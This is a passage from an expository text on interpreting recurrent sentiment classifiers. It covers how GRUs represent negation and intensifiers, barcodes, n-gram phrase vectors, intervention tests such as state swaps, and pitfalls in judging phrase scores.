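Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first tested this idea on a toy language where they had set the rules themselves. Its ordinary words have values from −2 to +2, which we can call "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. A short text shows the rules at work:

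| Word | Value added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 1 |
| extremely | 0 | 1 |
| bad | −2 | −1 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| the | 0 | −1 |
| awesome | −2 | −3 |
| bad | +1 | −2 |
| good | −1 | −3 |
| good | +1 | −2 |

The last "good" is the fifth word after "not", so it counts as positive again.

They generated random 50-word texts and trained a GRU to output the running total after every word. This is easier to learn than sentiment classification, where the network receives a single label for a whole review.

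The modifiers "extremely" and "not" both pushed the trained GRU's state off its line attractor. The state stayed off for one word after "extremely" and four words after "not", exactly the number of words each modifier's rule covers. The input Jacobian at the state just after the modifier predicted the next word's effect on the output to within about 8% on average.

In the GRU, "extremely" activated a recurrent mode that disappears almost at once, while "not" activated a pair of modes that make the state rotate as it returns. The GRU probably used a pair for "not" because a single fading entry like $b$ can't follow that word's rule, which requires the effect to stay at full strength for four words and then stop.

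### Finding the modifiers in a trained network

In real reviews nobody knows in advance which words act as modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore searched for them in a GRU trained on Yelp. They took a fixed point $h^*$ on the line, fed the network one word $x_{mod}$ and computed how much the input Jacobian changed:

$$h_{mod} = f(x_{mod}, h^*), \qquad \Delta J = J_{inp}(h_{mod}) - J_{inp}(h^*).$$

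Both Jacobians use a neutral current word, so $\Delta J$ shows only the effect of the preceding word. Its size was measured for each of the 10,000 most common words using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Most words changed the Jacobian very little, while a few changed it a lot. Words were selected if the norm of the change was above 0.1, an arbitrary cutoff that reportedly has little effect on the results. The selected words included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and also some that a linguist might not have listed, such as "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". "Zero" and "two" make sense in reviews that mention star ratings.

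The main advantage of the search is that it needs no list of modifiers and no human ratings. However, it can miss multi-word modifiers, such as "used to be", because it feeds the network one word at a time. The norm also adds up changes for the entire vocabulary, so a word that strongly affects only one or two others could fall below the cutoff. And a word with a large norm may not change sentiment, because much of the change may not affect the readout.

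### Barcodes

To see what a modifier does to sentiment, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo multiply $\Delta J$ by the readout vector on one side and a test word $x$ on the other:

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w^\top \Delta J\, x.$$

A modifier's barcode is a set of 200 numbers drawn side by side. Each number is the change that the modifier makes to one test word's effect on the logit. The test words are 100 positive and 100 negative words, chosen by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier.

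The barcode for "the" was close to zero everywhere. "Extremely" had positive values for positive words and negative values for negative words, so it strengthened both. "Not" generally lowered the effect of positive words and strongly raised the effect of negative ones. In the invented network, "not" has a barcode of −2 for "good" and +2 for "bad".

Like an interaction score, a barcode excludes the modifier's own constant effect, and its sign doesn't show whether the modifier reverses a word or only weakens it. To tell these apart, one has to add the barcode value to the word's usual effect. If "good" normally adds 0.5 to the logit, it still adds 0.2 with a barcode value of −0.3, but subtracts 0.3 with a value of −0.8.

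### Two directions for all modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states just after each selected modifier and found that, leaving out the direction of the line itself, just two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance. They call the plane formed by these directions the modifier subspace. Within it, negators lie on one side and intensifiers on the other, like the positive and negative values of $b$ in the invented network.

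These directions are easy to overlook because they contribute too little to the variation in hidden states to appear in its two largest components, which are what researchers usually plot.

The two directions change the effects of later words in broadly similar ways but fade at different speeds. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured the fading by following each modifier with padding tokens, and found mean time constants of 2.6 words for one direction and 4.3 for the other. After five words, about 15% of the first effect and 31% of the second remain. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the scope of modifiers as lasting for "tens of tokens", which seems too long, since even the slower effect is down to 10% after ten words. Real words may also speed up or slow down the return to the line, which a test with padding can't measure.

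The faster direction seems to handle pairs of neighboring words. It strongly changes the effect of "stars", while the slower direction does not. "Zero" and "five" move the state only along the faster direction, which fits their use in phrases like "zero stars" and "five stars".

Because the modifiers share so few directions, a short formula can describe the Jacobian after any of them:

$$J_{inp}(h_{mod}) \approx J_{inp}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left[(h_{mod} - h^*)^\top u_p\right] C_p.$$

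Each $u_p$ is a direction in the state space, and each $C_p$ is a fixed matrix. The bracket is a number that measures how far the modifier has pushed the state along $u_p$, and the matrix determines how that push changes the effect of every word. The model is bilinear, meaning the added terms are proportional to both the push and the next word. It captured 83% of the variation in the Jacobian with one term, 96% with two and 98% with three. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated these figures on the same modifier words they used to fit the model, so the figures describe how simple the pattern is but don't test predictions for new words.

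The invented network is an exact example with one term. Its direction $u_1$ is the $b$ axis, and its matrix has one nonzero entry, −2.

Each word has its own column in $C_p$, so "not" can change "good" and "superb" by amounts that aren't proportional to their usual effects. This fits the human ratings, in which negation affects words unevenly.

### Gated and plain networks

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the analysis on an LSTM and found much the same pattern. They also tested an update-gate network, which is simpler and has a single gate, and a plain Elman network. All the gated networks gave different outputs for "awesome", "extremely awesome" and "not awesome", and for the same phrases with "awful", but the Elman network's output barely changed.

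The accuracies on Yelp are consistent with this. The update-gate network reached 95.67% and the LSTM 95.05%, but the Elman network reached only 92.96%, slightly below the bag-of-words model. Shuffling the words lowered the accuracy of the gated networks but not of the Elman network, so the Elman network apparently did not use word order.

Elman networks do learn a line attractor, so what this one lacked was a clear modifier subspace. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that it was too hard to train, since in theory the design can implement the same mechanism. Its input Jacobian at state $h$ is

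$$J_{inp}(h) = \mathrm{diag}\left[1 - \tanh^2(U h)\right] W,$$

so "not" can flatten some entries and leave others sensitive. Suppose "good" raises one entry that counts as positive and, less strongly, another that counts as negative. If "not" saturates the first entry, the second decides the outcome, and "good" now lowers the logit. A gate does this more directly, because it can shut an entry off without first driving its value to an extreme.

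### Phrases at the start of a text

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised that the Yelp GRU's learned starting state was far from the line attractor. Its barcode resembled that of "extremely", with stronger effects for both positive and negative words. The state also had a large component along both modifier directions. This explains why the network amplifies the opening words of a review.

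Because direct feed puts the phrase at the start, it can exaggerate some scores and shrink others. In the invented network, we can imitate the learned starting state by setting $b$ to −0.5:

| Phrase | Change in output from a state on the line | Change in output from the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | +2 |
| bad | −1 | −2 |
| extremely good | +2 | +2.8 |
| not good | −1 | −0.2 |

The single words look twice as strong, but "not good" looks almost neutral, because the starting state and "not" push $b$ in opposite directions and partly cancel. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that this network is bad at negation. A real network may not simply add the two pushes. The gated networks still responded clearly to "not awesome", so any cancellation in them was only partial.

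One remedy is to feed the network about 20 padding tokens before the phrase. Modifier effects decay with a time constant of 4.3 words, so less than 1% of the starting state's modifier effect then remains. Another remedy is to start from a fixed point on the line. In either case, the phrase's score is the final output minus the output after the same number of neutral words. This measurement is worth repeating from several points on the line, since Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used a single point throughout their analysis.

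A zero starting state may also lie off the line, so using one doesn't rule out a modifier effect. The n-gram vectors take each word's own contribution $g(x_t)$ from the zero state. If that state acts as an intensifier, the expansion overstates the word's contribution everywhere in the text. Computing the barcode of the zero state would show whether it does.

### Two accounts of "not good"

Sun and Lu describe the network as representing "not good" by multiplying the vector for "not" by a matrix specific to "good". In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's account, "not" changes the network's state, and the new state changes the effect of "good". Both accounts can describe the same mechanism, though they sound different.

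In the invented network, the vector of "not" is $(0, 1)$, and differentiating the update gives the matrix of "good":

$$A(\text{good}) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v_{1:2} = A(\text{good})\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -2 \\ 0.8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The bigram "not good" has a polarity score of −2, which is also the barcode value of "not" for "good". For "not bad", both values are +2. Both accounts give "not good" an output of −1, but Sun and Lu's method keeps the contribution of "good" at +1 and assigns −2 to the bigram, while in the other account the contribution of "good" changes from +1 to −1.

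The two measures agree because a mixed second derivative doesn't depend on the order of differentiation. The amount by which "good" changes the effect of the earlier state equals the amount by which the earlier state changes the effect of "good". In a real network, the bigram's score also includes whatever would remain of "not" after a neutral word, so one has to subtract that part before comparing the score with a barcode.

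The agreement ends when higher-order terms matter, because the two methods simplify different things. Sun and Lu treat the earlier state as small but the current word exactly, while a barcode treats the current word as small but the earlier state exactly. An Elman network with one hidden entry shows the difference. Suppose "not" leaves a recurrent input of 0.5, and "good" and "bad" supply 0.5 and −0.5. The interaction scores are then:

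| Interaction of "not" with | True value | Expansion around zero | Barcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| bad | 0 | −0.11 | +0.11 |

The expansion around zero and the barcode each capture about half of the effect of "not". The expansion again gives "not" the same effect on both words, while in the barcode it pushes them in opposite directions.

Barcodes are clearly better than the expansion around zero when gates flip completely. In the hypothetical LSTM from the comparison of decomposition methods, "not good" has a true logit of −0.63, but the expansion around zero gives +0.55. The input Jacobian at the state after "not" gives −0.99, which has the right sign but is too large in magnitude because the Jacobian ignores the flattening of $\tanh$.

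A barcode describes how one word affects another but doesn't provide a vector for the phrase, so it can't replace an n-gram vector. A sensible procedure is to extract the n-gram vector and check it against the barcode. If the two give different directions for the interaction, comparing them with the network's true outputs from a state on the line can show which is right.

### More classes and other tasks

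In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) later applied the fixed-point analysis to gated networks that sort texts into more than two classes. For news topics, the line becomes a triangle with three classes and a tetrahedron with four. In general, $N$ classes need $N - 1$ dimensions, because only the differences between the class scores matter.

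When the network had to predict a rating of one to five stars, more than 98% of the variation in its states lay in a plane. Aitken and colleagues interpret the plane's two dimensions roughly as sentiment and intensity. "Horrible" had a different effect from several uses of a milder word like "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. A single polarity score would therefore lose part of what such a network stores about a phrase. A strong penalty on the weights reduced the number of dimensions, so the task alone doesn't determine it.

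The pattern is different again in intent detection, where a network has to recognize what a user wants, such as playing music or checking the weather. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained networks on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, and found a limited number of separate fixed points instead of a continuous surface. Their extended study, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), reports that a GRU with 16 hidden entries had only three stable points for the seven intents, plus four saddle points, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. The final states still formed seven clear clusters. Requests are short, so the network may not need a stable point for each intent.

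The 2026 study also used ATIS, a set of flight enquiries in which almost 74% of examples have the same intent. Requests about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the matching readout vector pointed in a poor direction and the network missed three quarters of those requests. A clear pattern in the hidden states, like one found by a sentiment probe, doesn't guarantee that the output uses it.

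Neither intent study computes changes in the input Jacobian, and Aitken and colleagues concentrate on how evidence accumulates. Their results show that the search for fixed points works on other tasks, but do not show that modifiers act there as they do in the Yelp GRU.

It is also uncertain how often networks trained on the same task find the same solution. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that their weights differ widely but their fixed points are arranged in the same way. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that don't move along slow or fixed points when performing a task that is usually solved with line attractors. Anyone who wants to use barcodes should therefore first check that the network has a line attractor.

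Attention-based models must handle negation differently, since they don't carry a single state from word to word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention brings information about "not" to the position of the negated word, where the model builds a new, negated representation. The model also suppresses the original meaning, but this has a smaller effect.

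## Testing whether the network relies on the extracted phrases

The comparisons with human ratings and the tests on word pairs don't show whether a trained network relies on the extracted phrases. The weakest check is to build a simpler classifier from the extracted phrases and measure its accuracy. Retraining a network that contains only first-order terms is somewhat more informative. The strongest evidence comes from changing the trained network's state and watching the output, but nobody seems to have done this with n-gram vectors.

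### Rules made from phrases

Murdoch and Szlam turned an LSTM's word scores into a ranked list of phrases, each assigned to one class. To classify a text, their program returns the class of the first phrase on the list that appears in the text. The table gives test accuracies for three ways of scoring the phrases.

| Classifier | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% |
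| Rules from successive cell differences | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

All three sets of rules use the same matching procedure, so the large gap on Yelp is good evidence that cell decomposition finds more predictive phrases than gradients do. On SST, cell decomposition did slightly worse than the simpler cell differences.

These accuracies give only a range for how often the rules agree with the LSTM. On Yelp, the LSTM is wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the rules on 13.5%, so they agree on between 81.8% of reviews, if they never err on the same one, and 91.2%, if the rules repeat all the LSTM's errors. On SST the range is 63.5% to 88.9%. Murdoch and Szlam could have measured the agreement directly but report only accuracy.

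A phrase's score can also be right even when the rule based on it misclassifies a review. One SST review praises a film as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM classified it correctly, while the rules stopped at "mess" and labelled it negative. The LSTM may well have treated "mess" as negative too, but the other words outweighed it. Adding up the scores within each review would avoid this error, but it wouldn't test whether the LSTM relies on the phrases, because cell decomposition scores add up to the LSTM's logit by construction.

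### Bag-of-words with modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built their simpler model from a description of the mechanism instead of a list of phrases. It is a bag-of-words model in which modifier words temporarily change the weights of later words:

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\beta(x_t) + a_t\,\beta_{mod}(x_t)\right], \qquad a_t = \sum_m \alpha_m\, e^{-s_m/\tau_m}.$$

Here $\beta(x_t)$ is the word's ordinary weight and $\beta_{mod}(x_t)$ is a second weight that applies only after a modifier. The inner sum covers earlier modifiers, $s_m$ is the number of words since modifier $m$, and $\alpha_m$ and $\tau_m$ are its strength and time constant. Suppose "good" has both weights equal to 1, and "not" has a strength of −2 and a time constant of 4. "Good" then adds −0.56 directly after "not" and +0.43 five words after "not".

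The published model has 400 modifiers and three sets of modifier weights. As printed, all three sets share the same $a_t$, so together they are equivalent to the single set above. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tried versions with special effects at the start and end of the review.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end effects, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
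| With modifiers that rescale a word's ordinary weight | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers and start and end effects, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, modifiers that only rescale each word's ordinary weight close about half of the gap between bag-of-words and the GRU. Using separate weights closes about 80% of it, and the fullest model closes about 90%. The gain from separate weights is consistent with the barcodes, in which "not" affects different words unevenly.

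On IMDB, the GRU is only 0.16 points better than bag-of-words, and the augmented model beats the GRU by more than a point. The augmented model must be using something that this GRU misses or uses badly, so its accuracy is poor evidence about how the GRU works. The same could be true on Yelp, where the augmented model also learned its weights from the reviews rather than copying them from the GRU.

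Overall accuracy is also a coarse measure because most reviews are easy to classify. On Yelp, the GRU and plain bag-of-words are both right so often that they must agree on at least 89% of reviews. A better test would use only the reviews on which those two disagree and count how often the augmented model's prediction matches the GRU's.

### Retraining with only first-order terms

In the simplified recurrent models that Sun and Lu trained from scratch, the hidden state is exactly a sum of n-gram vectors. The table gives test results for the GRU, its simplified version and the version that uses only the longest n-gram.

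| Task and measure | GRU | Simplified GRU | Longest n-gram only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, accuracy | 84.9% | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 87.2% | 89.6% | 50.2% |
| News topics, accuracy | 91.6% | 91.3% | 84.4% |
| Relations between nouns, F1 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 52.6 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 110.1 | 111.1 | 138.8 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 136.8 | 140.2 | 160.0 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

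On sentiment, the simplified GRU is at least as accurate as the standard GRU. Its lead on SST is within the variation between runs. Its lead on IMDB is larger, but the spectral normalization that Sun and Lu applied to the standard networks may have lowered the GRU's accuracy. On language modeling the simplified GRU is slightly worse, and Sun and Lu suggest that the higher-order terms contain extra information that helps there. The LSTM results follow the same pattern. The simplified model reaches 85.4% on SST, compared with 84.4% for the standard LSTM, but its perplexity on Penn Treebank is 113.2, compared with 109.8.

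The longest n-gram does well on single sentences but is no better than chance on IMDB. If each later word's matrix shrinks the first word's vector by 5%, 0.004% of its length remains after 200 words. In the full sum, recent words still contribute because their vectors have passed through few matrices.

These results show that n-gram vectors are sufficient for classifying sentiment, but not that an ordinary GRU uses them to do so. Training adapts the weights to whatever terms the model has, so a simplified GRU learns a solution that works without gates that flip completely, while an ordinary GRU can use such gates. The distinction matters for the Yelp LSTM described earlier, where a linear model trained from scratch did far better than the linearized LSTM.

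A more convincing test would keep the trained network and replace only its state. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, using GRUs that read a list of up to six letters into one vector and then wrote the list in reverse. They fitted a formula that builds the vector by adding up a term for each letter in its position, then gave the formula's vector to the original GRU's output half. In all ten networks, at least 99.98% of the reversed lists were still correct. A formula that described each letter's place by its two neighbors instead of its position did worse despite having far more parameters, so the test can reject a plausible description.

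McCoy and colleagues caution that a successful formula may contain more information than the network does. They also fitted their formula to the network's states, while n-gram vectors are computed from the weights. The equivalent test for sentiment would replace the hidden state with the context vector halfway through a review, run the trained network on the rest, and count how many predictions change. Sun and Lu don't report such a test.

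### Disturbing the trained network

The simplest test is to shuffle the words of each review. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU by four points. This shows that the network uses word order, but it doesn't show which phrases it uses. Shuffling also creates misleading new phrases, for example by moving "not" in front of the wrong adjective, and these may account for some of the lost accuracy.

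Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's projection experiment is much more specific. They took the directions along which modifier words push the state, and removed the state's component in those directions after every word:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - M M^\top h_t.$$

The columns of $M$ are three perpendicular unit vectors. Removing these directions made the network respond to "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." much as it did to the same review without the negations. It could still add up the sentiment of separate words. Test accuracy fell about as much as it did after shuffling, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

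This is the best evidence that a trained sentiment network relies on something researchers extracted from it, but the random control could be stricter. In a network with 300 hidden entries, three random directions contain on average only 1% of the state's squared length, so removing them may do little damage because it removes so little. The network lost its response to modifiers but kept its response to ordinary words, which is more persuasive than the comparison with the random control because general damage would have affected both.

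In the toy language with known rules, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad" by removing a single mode from the state after "extremely". For "not", they had to remove a pair of modes.

The narrower experiment described in the introduction removed only the modifier component of the GRU's learned starting state, which lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points. Training accuracy fell by a similar 0.23 points, or 1,150 reviews, so the small drop in test accuracy is unlikely to be noise. Padding the ends of reviews lowered test accuracy by 0.05 points, which brings the combined loss to 0.22 points. Adding start and end effects to the bag-of-words model that already had modifiers raised its accuracy by 0.23 points. The similarity between this gain and the combined loss may be partly luck, but it suggests that the augmented model describes these effects fairly well.

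All these projections affect many phrases at once. They show that the GRU needs its modifier directions, but not that it uses the vector extracted for one occurrence of "not good".

### A test for n-gram vectors

A test of whether the network relies on an extracted phrase has to change the hidden state while the network still has words to read, and compare the outcome with a correct result. Subtracting the vector for "not good" from the last hidden state and checking whether the logit rises can't fail as a test. Because the readout is linear, subtracting any vector $v$ from the last state changes the logit by exactly $-w^\top v$, whether or not the network represents phrases with such vectors.

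A swap provides both. Take two texts that begin with "not good" and "very good" and then continue identically. At the word "good", change the state of the first text to

$$\hat h_2 = h_2 - v_{\text{not good}} + v_{\text{very good}},$$

and let the network read the rest. If the vectors describe what the network uses, the final logit should match the one it gives for the second text without any intervention. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the same standard to state swaps in looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times. There the key question is whether a swap produces the corresponding counterfactual computation or merely degrades the model.

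The two-entry Elman network with $U = I$ and $w = (1, 1)$ illustrates a possible result. "Very" has the vector $(0.5, 0)$, and the word after "good" has the vector $(0.8, 0)$.

| State after the second word | Logit at that point | Logit after the third word |
|---|---|---|
| "Not good", unchanged | 0.43 | 1.26 |
| "Very good", unchanged (the target) | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| "Not good" with the n-gram vectors swapped | 1.42 | 1.62 |
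| "Not good" with a control vector of equal length added | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| "Not good" with the vectors of "not" and "very" alone swapped | 0.93 | 1.28 |

The control vector matches the change made by the n-gram swap in both length and immediate effect on the logit. Matching length alone would make the test too easy, because most random directions barely affect the readout. After one more word, the n-gram swap is within 0.01 of the target and the control is 0.24 away. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used a similar graded control in transformers, replacing a state with others of the same length whose directions ranged from nearly identical to fully random.

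Swapping the untransformed vectors of "not" and "very" tests whether the phrase matters or only its first word. In the example, this swap fails because "good" has already changed the contribution of "not" to the state. If the swap worked as well as the n-gram swap when both were tried in a real network, there would be little reason to say that the extracted vector represents a phrase.

When the modifier is in the middle of a text, swapping one vector isn't enough. If "not" is word $i$, replacing it changes every n-gram that starts at or before $i$, so the full swap is

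$$\hat h_t = h_t + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\left(v^{new}_{j:t} - v^{old}_{j:t}\right).$$

In an LSTM, one must change both the cell half and the hidden half, since both influence later words.

Let $\ell_A$ be the final logit of the unchanged first text, $\ell_B$ the target and $\hat\ell$ the logit after the swap. Over many pairs of texts, a suitable measure of success is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum(\hat\ell - \ell_B)^2}{\sum(\ell_A - \ell_B)^2}.$$

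A perfect swap gives $R = 1$, and doing nothing gives $R = 0$. One should also report $R$ for each control, and break down the results by the number of words between the swap and the end of the text.

One should also check whether the network could plausibly reach the altered states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention pushed states away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later computation ignores it, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use and so produce misleading support for a hypothesis. In the example, the control vector gives the second entry a value of 2.07, which no Elman network can reach. With hundreds of entries, one can discard such controls and draw new ones.

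A successful swap would show that the network's later computation uses the n-gram vector as the phrase's contribution, but not that this is the only good description. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) found that removing either of two almost entirely different sets of components from the language model Mamba-2 had similar effects. N-gram vectors should therefore be compared with the vectors from contextual decomposition in the same test. A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because the network could rely on the phrase even if first-order terms approximate it poorly.

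### The closest existing experiments

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, came closest to this test. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. They then tried to change one or more symbols in the stored state, and counted an attempt as successful only if the network produced the whole altered sequence.

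One method looked for a separate set of directions for each symbol, and another for each pair of neighboring symbols. A third added the difference between a vector for the new symbol and one for the old, scaled by an amount that depended on the symbol's position.

| Hidden entries | Single symbols | Pairs | Scaled differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
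| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The middle-sized GRUs seem to store pairs, which is encouraging for finding bigrams. The smallest GRUs store all symbols along the same directions at different magnitudes, so swapping directions fails even though the network holds the information. When Csordás and colleagues used fixed scaling instead of learning it, the intervention's success rate in the 64-entry network fell to 21%. N-gram vectors can represent changes of scale, because each later word's matrix can shrink the contribution of earlier words. But Csordás and colleagues fitted their vectors to make the intervention work, and repeating symbols is a very different task from judging a review.

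*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tests which directions in a recurrent network's state matter when the network controls an agent. Starting an episode with a state from a solved episode reduced the typical time to converge from about 250 steps to 50. Randomizing all directions except those thought to matter left the time at 50 steps, while randomizing those directions instead returned it to 250. The same idea would work for sentiment. One could keep a text's context vector but replace the rest of its state with the corresponding part from another text, and then do the reverse.

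State-space models such as Mamba are easier to test because, within a layer, their recurrent update is linear in the previous state. Each layer's state is therefore an exact sum of terms, one for each earlier token, much like the sum of n-gram vectors. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) deleted such terms while models completed 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music. Blocking the flow from the subject's tokens to the last token in later-middle layers consistently made the correct answer less likely. Blocking only the slowest-fading third of the features had a similar effect, while blocking the fastest-fading third had almost none.

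Deleting a term can have strange effects, however. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's own contribution in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1 regardless of its earlier value, and they don't explain why. A deletion can also be incomplete. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that Mamba mixes neighboring tokens before the recurrent step, so the terms for the next three tokens still contain information about the token whose term was deleted. In a GRU, subtracting the n-gram vector for "not good" would similarly leave behind any effect of "not" that the first-order expansion misses.

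The effect of an intervention also depends on which part of the network is changed. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tried to steer Mamba-3 towards a chosen answer. Changing only the recurrent state succeeded in 16 of 90 trials, but changing both the recurrent state and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, never succeeded. A single-layer GRU has no residual stream, so a first test of n-gram vectors would be simpler in a GRU than in a modern language model.

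## What a readable phrase score does not show

A network can give "not good" a negative score that matches people's ratings without having learned anything about negation. The score may depend more on the rule used to divide the hidden state, or on pretrained word vectors, than on what the network learned in training.

### Many splits fit the same state

An exact sum is weak evidence for a decomposition because it rules out very few alternatives. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of $T$ phrase vectors, $h_T = v_1 + \cdots + v_T$. If we add a vector $d_i$ to each $v_i$, and the $d_i$ add up to zero, the total is still $h_T$. For a 20-word sentence and a hidden state with 300 entries, we can choose 19 × 300 = 5,700 numbers freely. Most of the resulting decompositions are absurd, but the sum alone can't exclude them.

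The published methods are a few sensible choices from this enormous set, and their scores differ. In the hypothetical LSTM, contextual decomposition (CD) gives "good" in "not good" a score of +0.64, while cell decomposition gives it −0.63. On the real LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained, the correlation between a method's scores and the same human ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.57 across eight methods, so at least some of them measure different things.

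The usual reply is to add requirements, such as context independence. This does help. Suppose that only n-grams ending at the current word count, as in Sun and Lu's expansion, and that each vector depends only on its own words. If the vectors must also add up exactly to the hidden state for every text, there is just one solution:

$$v^*_{i:t} = h(x_i \ldots x_t) - h(x_{i+1} \ldots x_t).$$

Here $h(\ldots)$ is the state the network reaches from a zero state after reading only those words. The solution is unique because the sums for the two texts contain the same vectors except for $v^*_{i:t}$. Sun and Lu's n-gram vectors are first-order approximations of these exact vectors.

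But someone still has to decide which phrases count. If every run of consecutive words counts, wherever it ends, the same requirements give a different answer. In the two-entry Elman network with $U = I$ and $w = (1, 1)$, "very" alone has an output of 0.50, "good" 0.90 and "very good" 1.36. The two ways of counting divide the 1.36 as follows:

| Phrases that count | "very" | "good" | "very good" | Sum |
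|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those ending at the last word | not counted | 0.90 | +0.46 | 1.36 |
| All runs of words | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.04 | 1.36 |

Both rows are exact and independent of context, but the bigram's score has opposite signs in them because they measure different things. The +0.46 is what "very" adds to a text that already contains "good", and the −0.04 is what the pair adds beyond its separate words. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could easily misjudge whether the network has learned intensification.

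*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied the problem in networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple Boolean functions, such as "A or B". According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the search found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, and many remained even among those that were both accurate and as small as possible.

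*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. A modest version for phrase scores would be to score each phrase with several methods and report the range. If CD, direct feed and the first-order expansion all give "not good" a negative score, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of method. If the signs differ, the argument shouldn't rest on any single score.

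### Agreement tests the network and the method together

A faithful method reproduces its network's mistakes, so when a phrase score differs from people's judgments, the error may come from either the network or the method. Agreement doesn't show that a method is faithful either, since one that looked up words in a sentiment dictionary without using the network might match people's judgments more often than a faithful one.

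Sun and Lu trained a simplified GRU on words and phrases from SST. In the scores they show for a sentence with "never", the word "loses" is strongly positive, although few people would call it a positive word.

N-gram vectors are exact in the simplified GRU, so the method did not cause this. This model's logit rises when its whole input is "loses".

The reason the model learned this is less clear. Reviewers may use "loses" mostly in praise, as in "never loses its charm". SST also supplies nested phrases as separate training examples, so one such sentence can add several positive examples that contain the word. Counting the labels of the training examples that contain "loses" would test this explanation. The score could also be an accident of one training run. If so, it should change when the model is retrained from a different random start.

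Sun and Lu write that the n-grams beginning with "never" are "consequently" mostly positive, as if this followed from the positive score of "loses". But the vector for "never loses" is $A(\text{loses})\,g(\text{never})$, which doesn't contain $g(\text{loses})$. The pattern also doesn't look much like negation, because a person who understands "never loses" reverses a negative verb, and the model scores "loses" itself as positive. It may have learned little more than that these words appear in favorable reviews. Someone who saw only the positive scores of the longer n-grams might think the model understood a negated verb.

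One way to test whether a method's phrase scores reflect what the network learned is to train the network to associate sentiment with a word people consider neutral, so that the method can't pass by matching human ratings. For example, one could add the word "purple" to negative training reviews only, confirm that the word now changes the network's predictions, and check whether the word's phrase scores turn negative.

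Another way to test the score is to derive a prediction from it. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, argues that an interpretability claim should predict when a model will fail. If "loses" is positive for Sun and Lu's model, the model should misclassify negative sentences that contain the word more often than similar sentences without it. If it doesn't, the score of the isolated word is weak evidence of how the model processes the word in a sentence.

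### Convincing results from untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and gives similar examples from neural networks.

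In one of them, the paper trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of IMDB reviews from BERT. Each probe used the average of a layer's vectors over 1,000 sentences, with cross-validation. The paper then ran the same procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the untrained copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

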